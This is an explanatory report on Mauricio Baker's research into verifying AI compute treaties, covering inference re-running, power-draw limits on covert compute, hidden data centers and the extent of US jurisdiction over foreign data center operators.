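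Re-running a company's work also looks more practical than it did. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. An honest re-run may therefore not match the original exactly, and a violator could try to pass off cheating as rounding error. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that outputs match to the last bit if the inspector knows details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chip was processing together. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

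Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors might not need the same hardware as the company. One of Baker's interviewees had warned that imitating AI chips this way could cost around 10,000 times as much as using them, limiting the method to very small samples. *DiFR* (2025) is more cautious about exact matching because real services mix many kinds of chips and software. It expects statistical checks to remain necessary. A treaty could narrow this disagreement by requiring companies to record their exact setup. Both papers deal with running models, so they leave open how to check training.

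The results for analog sensors are less encouraging. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much secret computation a power meter could fail to rule out. They express this amount as β, a fraction of what the chip could do at full capacity with the declared type of arithmetic. The secret work has to fit within the energy an honest job might have used and the time the declared work leaves free.

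On Nvidia's A100 chip, β was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others. This case assumes a violator gets every possible advantage at once, which may be impossible. But in a test, the authors hid computation worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity without the total energy looking suspicious.

Extra checks and assumptions reduced β to 0.059. They include re-running the declared work while observing the chip's clock speed, for which no reliable method is ready, and assuming that the secret work resembles two measured AI workloads. All the figures come from single chips and their built-in power counters, so an external meter on a whole data center could perform differently. The 2025 report had already paired sensors with re-running. The new results suggest that this pairing is essential and that power readings add little protection if the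 other checks fail.

Hidden data centers may be the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, including Baker's, and judged that as the compute needed for a violation fell, the search for hidden chips would fail first. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Baker's definition of large-scale starts at thousands of chips, so some clusters that meet it would be too small for satellites to spot reliably. If a state actively hid its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000.

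The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But a violator will look for the weakest check, so good taps and sensors would add little if this check failed. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about tracking new chips, because only a few companies can make them. They estimate that about a million existing AI chips could remain unaccounted for. Each year of untracked production makes the later search harder, which is a reason to start tracking chips well before any treaty.

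Some of this work could begin now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready to use, though they are labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using export controls to test methods such as video inspections of data centers. Governments could then learn from mistakes before an international agreement depended on the same methods.

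Researchers are also studying the politics of verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses past cooperation between the two countries to explore what they could verify together and where the limits lie. No states are known to have agreed to verified limits on AI. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, they agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither had explained how this commitment would work.

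## What else has Baker worked on, and what is the present role?

### RAND and Oxford

Baker now holds positions at RAND and Oxford, but two undated pages give different titles for his RAND role. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile lists him as a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND and a DPhil affiliate (Oxford calls its PhD a DPhil) doing research under the Department of Engineering Science. The MATS page for his current mentoring stream, *Mauricio Baker, Anjay Friedman*, lists him as a Technical AI Policy Research Scientist at RAND and a doctoral student.

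Both titles come from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which published his verification report. RAND's job advertisement *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist* describes that position as a fixed-term post at TASP for people who "contribute to and lead" research on AI and security. The fellow title is also used at TASP, since Lawfare's *Marianne Lu* uses it for another RAND researcher. An older MATS page lists the research scientist title with the note "by Jan '25", so Baker probably expected to hold it by January 2025. He may have become a fellow when he started the doctorate, while MATS kept the older title, but no source confirms this.

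The start dates are missing too. Baker spent two years at RAND before the doctorate, and his April 2023 paper lists a Stanford affiliation. If he joined RAND after that paper, the doctorate began in 2025 at the earliest.

On October 1, 2025, RAND merged TASP with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). CAST's research includes how governments can use compute as an instrument of AI policy, which fits Baker's work closely. Donors support much of the center's research, and RAND describes much of it as independently initiated.

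No RAND profile of Baker was found, and RAND's *Staff* page for CAST lists only the center's leadership. Conference proceedings published in July 2026 list him at RAND in Washington, but the paper dates from 2025, and authors don't always update their affiliations.

### Who has authority over a data center abroad?

Baker and seven co-authors first released that paper, a study of data centers outside the United States, nine days after the verification report. The study examines the legal authority that some governments may already have over their own companies' operations in other countries, whereas the report was about inspections that states would agree to.

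*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier proposal that the companies running data centers could help governments regulate AI by keeping records of who uses the chips, checking AI developers' commitments and refusing service to anyone who broke the rules. Aris Richardson of RAND is the first author and Baker is the last of eight. In some fields the last author is a supervisor, but the paper has no statement of who did what, so Baker's part is unknown.

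A government can claim authority over a data center in two main ways. The territorial principle of international law lets it regulate what happens on its own soil, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. A data center in Kenya with an American operator could be subject to both Kenyan and American law. Richardson and colleagues call the operator a "jurisdictional hook" for the American government. The United States and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored in other countries.

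This matters to governments that build data centers at home to gain "digital sovereignty". Richardson and colleagues define sovereignty in the traditional sense, as a state's supreme authority within its borders, and digital sovereignty as the extension of that idea to the state's digital environment. They warn that a legal claim alone doesn't give a government control, which also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. They estimate how many data centers a government could make a claim on, but don't test whether any government could make an operator comply.

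### What the data show

The team searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them. For each country, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about "sovereign compute projects", and turned to Google and industry databases when that gave no clear results. They then read the news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves and recorded 26 variables for each project. They finished collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. The projects include both planned and existing sites and total about $360 billion in investment.

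Few projects publish how many chips they have, so Richardson and colleagues use investment as a rough stand-in for computing capacity. They count a company as the operator if it runs the data center or provides cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
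| Chinese company, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a modest number of projects, but these are much larger than average. Chinese operators appear mostly in a few countries in Africa and South Asia, though the authors think they undercounted Chinese projects because public information on them is scarce. Only five countries had both American and Chinese operators.

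Richardson and colleagues write that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment, which seems slightly too high. They get this figure by adding the American and Chinese shares, but most of the Chinese share is for data centers in China, where a Chinese company isn't foreign. Chinese companies operating outside China account for only 1%, so the foreign share is closer to 49%, and the domestic share is about 15% instead of 11%. This small correction doesn't change their main point that a government can pay for a data center on its own territory and still have a foreign company running it.

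### How far could American authority reach?

The study's most striking figure is that the United States could have a legal claim on about 76% of the world's computing capacity. The calculation takes an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of capacity is on American soil, and adds 48% of the other 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

Using the 56% figure for AI projects gives about 80%.

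The global figure of 76% could be much higher, depending on who runs the investment with no known operator. If American companies ran all of it, their share outside the United States would be 84% and their global share about 93%. If the unknown operators were American as often as the known ones (75% of the time by investment), the global share would be about 88%. The authors treat 76% as an initial estimate and say it could be too high, because unreported Chinese data centers probably have few American operators.

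Combining the two sources has further problems. The title of the Synergy release refers to hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies, so 54% may not be right for all computing. Richardson and colleagues' data also include unbuilt sites. A dollar buys different amounts of computing in different countries, because construction, labour and shipping costs vary and large buyers get discounts.

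The search question may also have biased the sample. Asking about "sovereign" projects could turn up more domestically run data centers than a neutral question would. But the question also mentioned partnerships with large companies, which could have the opposite effect.

I would trust the direction of the result more than the number.

### Operators and export controls

Richardson and colleagues rank operators as possibly the second most far-reaching way for American policy to influence AI abroad, after export controls, which limit the countries that can buy advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In every AI project for which the team found information about the graphics chips, the chips were American designs.

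But export controls reduce American companies' sales and give other countries a reason to find substitutes. The controls' long-term strength also depends on the United States keeping its lead in key parts of the chip industry. Operators give the government some influence over chips already in foreign data centers. The authors suggest that the government look for ways to encourage American companies to keep running sites in strategic locations, though they expect it would have to negotiate its claims with the host countries.

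Using this lever could weaken it, because a host government that saw Washington cutting off customers through Amazon or Microsoft would have a strong reason to choose a local operator next time. Richardson and colleagues recognise that countries want digital sovereignty but don't estimate how quickly they would switch. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa already have over $10 billion in existing or planned projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

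Switching may be slow, because building local data centers is hard. About 12% of the projects had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. The rate was 36% in Russia, 30% in Malaysia and Pakistan, and 25% in the Netherlands, where the usual cause was environmental regulation. The authors advise governments to consider whether a capable foreign-operated data center would serve them better than a local project that might fail.

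An operator's legal ties would be of limited use for verification between rival countries. China would have little reason to accept an American cloud company's word that an American AI developer was following a treaty. China would still need something like the inspections and hardware checks in Baker's report.

### A wider list of open problems

Baker is also one of more than 30 contributors to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall led. It came out as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Because the paper has so many contributors, its conclusions are weak evidence of Baker's own views.

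Reuel and colleagues find that current tests of AI models are not robust or reliable enough for the rules that depend on them. They also describe the use of hardware to verify computing or confirm audit results as largely unproven, and Baker's 2025 report reaches a similar conclusion. They recommend that government bodies such as AI safety institutes do their own research on these problems as well as testing models. But they warn that technical fixes are unlikely to succeed without broader political and social measures.

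### Mentoring at MATS

Baker and Anjay Friedman now run a MATS stream on verifying how people use AI compute. Friedman is a RAND researcher who previously worked on AI security and emergency response, according to MATS's *Anjay Friedman*. Fellows could investigate the technical questions that determine whether a treaty is verifiable, help analyse the security of a proposed system, draft research plans, or recommend steps that government agencies or AI companies could take soon. Baker and Friedman say the projects need not be about hardware, as there are also open questions in software, machine learning and policy.

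The older stream was broader. Alongside the technical projects on treaty verification, Baker offered two ideas that he doesn't seem to have published on.

One was to apply metascience, the study of how research makes progress, to AI safety and governance. A team would review what is known about different ways of funding research and recommend some to governments and private donors. Baker's examples included ordinary research grants and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product if someone develops it. This is clearly relevant to his verification work, which depends on devices that nobody has yet built or tested enough.

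The other was to track how AI affects jobs. Baker thought governments and the public had little information about this beyond general economic statistics and anecdotes, and suggested large, regular surveys. The team would draft a survey and a budget and take them to an organisation that could run the survey. Better information could make the effects easier to foresee and manage. Baker added that if AI turned out to cause mass job loss, knowing this in advance "might also change government and public attitudes on AI acceleration". The comment suggests he thought public opinion could influence the speed of AI development.

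According to his profile on another MATS page, he works on AI hardware governance, "especially export controls" and the verification of international agreements, and is interested in policy options that the field might be overlooking. The profile for the current stream omits export controls, perhaps only because that stream is about verification. No publication by Baker mainly about export controls was found, and the data center study is the closest.

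### Advice to others

I also found no talk, interview or opinion article from 2025 or 2026 in which Baker sets out his own views. His opinions are easiest to find in the papers and the MATS project descriptions. He has advised other people working on verification.

He took part in an expert roundtable that informed the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on whether the technology for checking claims about advanced AI is feasible. Other participants included Miles Brundage, who worked on Baker's report, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The brief discusses a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing would confirm the notification before giving developers access to enough chips. Data center companies have much the same role in the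 study by Richardson and colleagues. The Board considers the system technically feasible but notes that developers could avoid some hardware checks by renting data centers in other jurisdictions.

The Board found much less agreement about building checks into hardware. Optimistic experts thought a system useful between states could be in large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. The Board doesn't name these experts, and the brief represents the Board's own views, so the brief isn't evidence of Baker's views.

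Baker also commented on the first draft of Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), which combines network taps and the re-running of AI workloads into one design. Each side would supply computers that it trusts, re-run samples of the declared work on them and compare the results. Cankaya argues that the lack of a shared vision is holding back research on verification, and wrote the draft partly to find out where other experts disagree.
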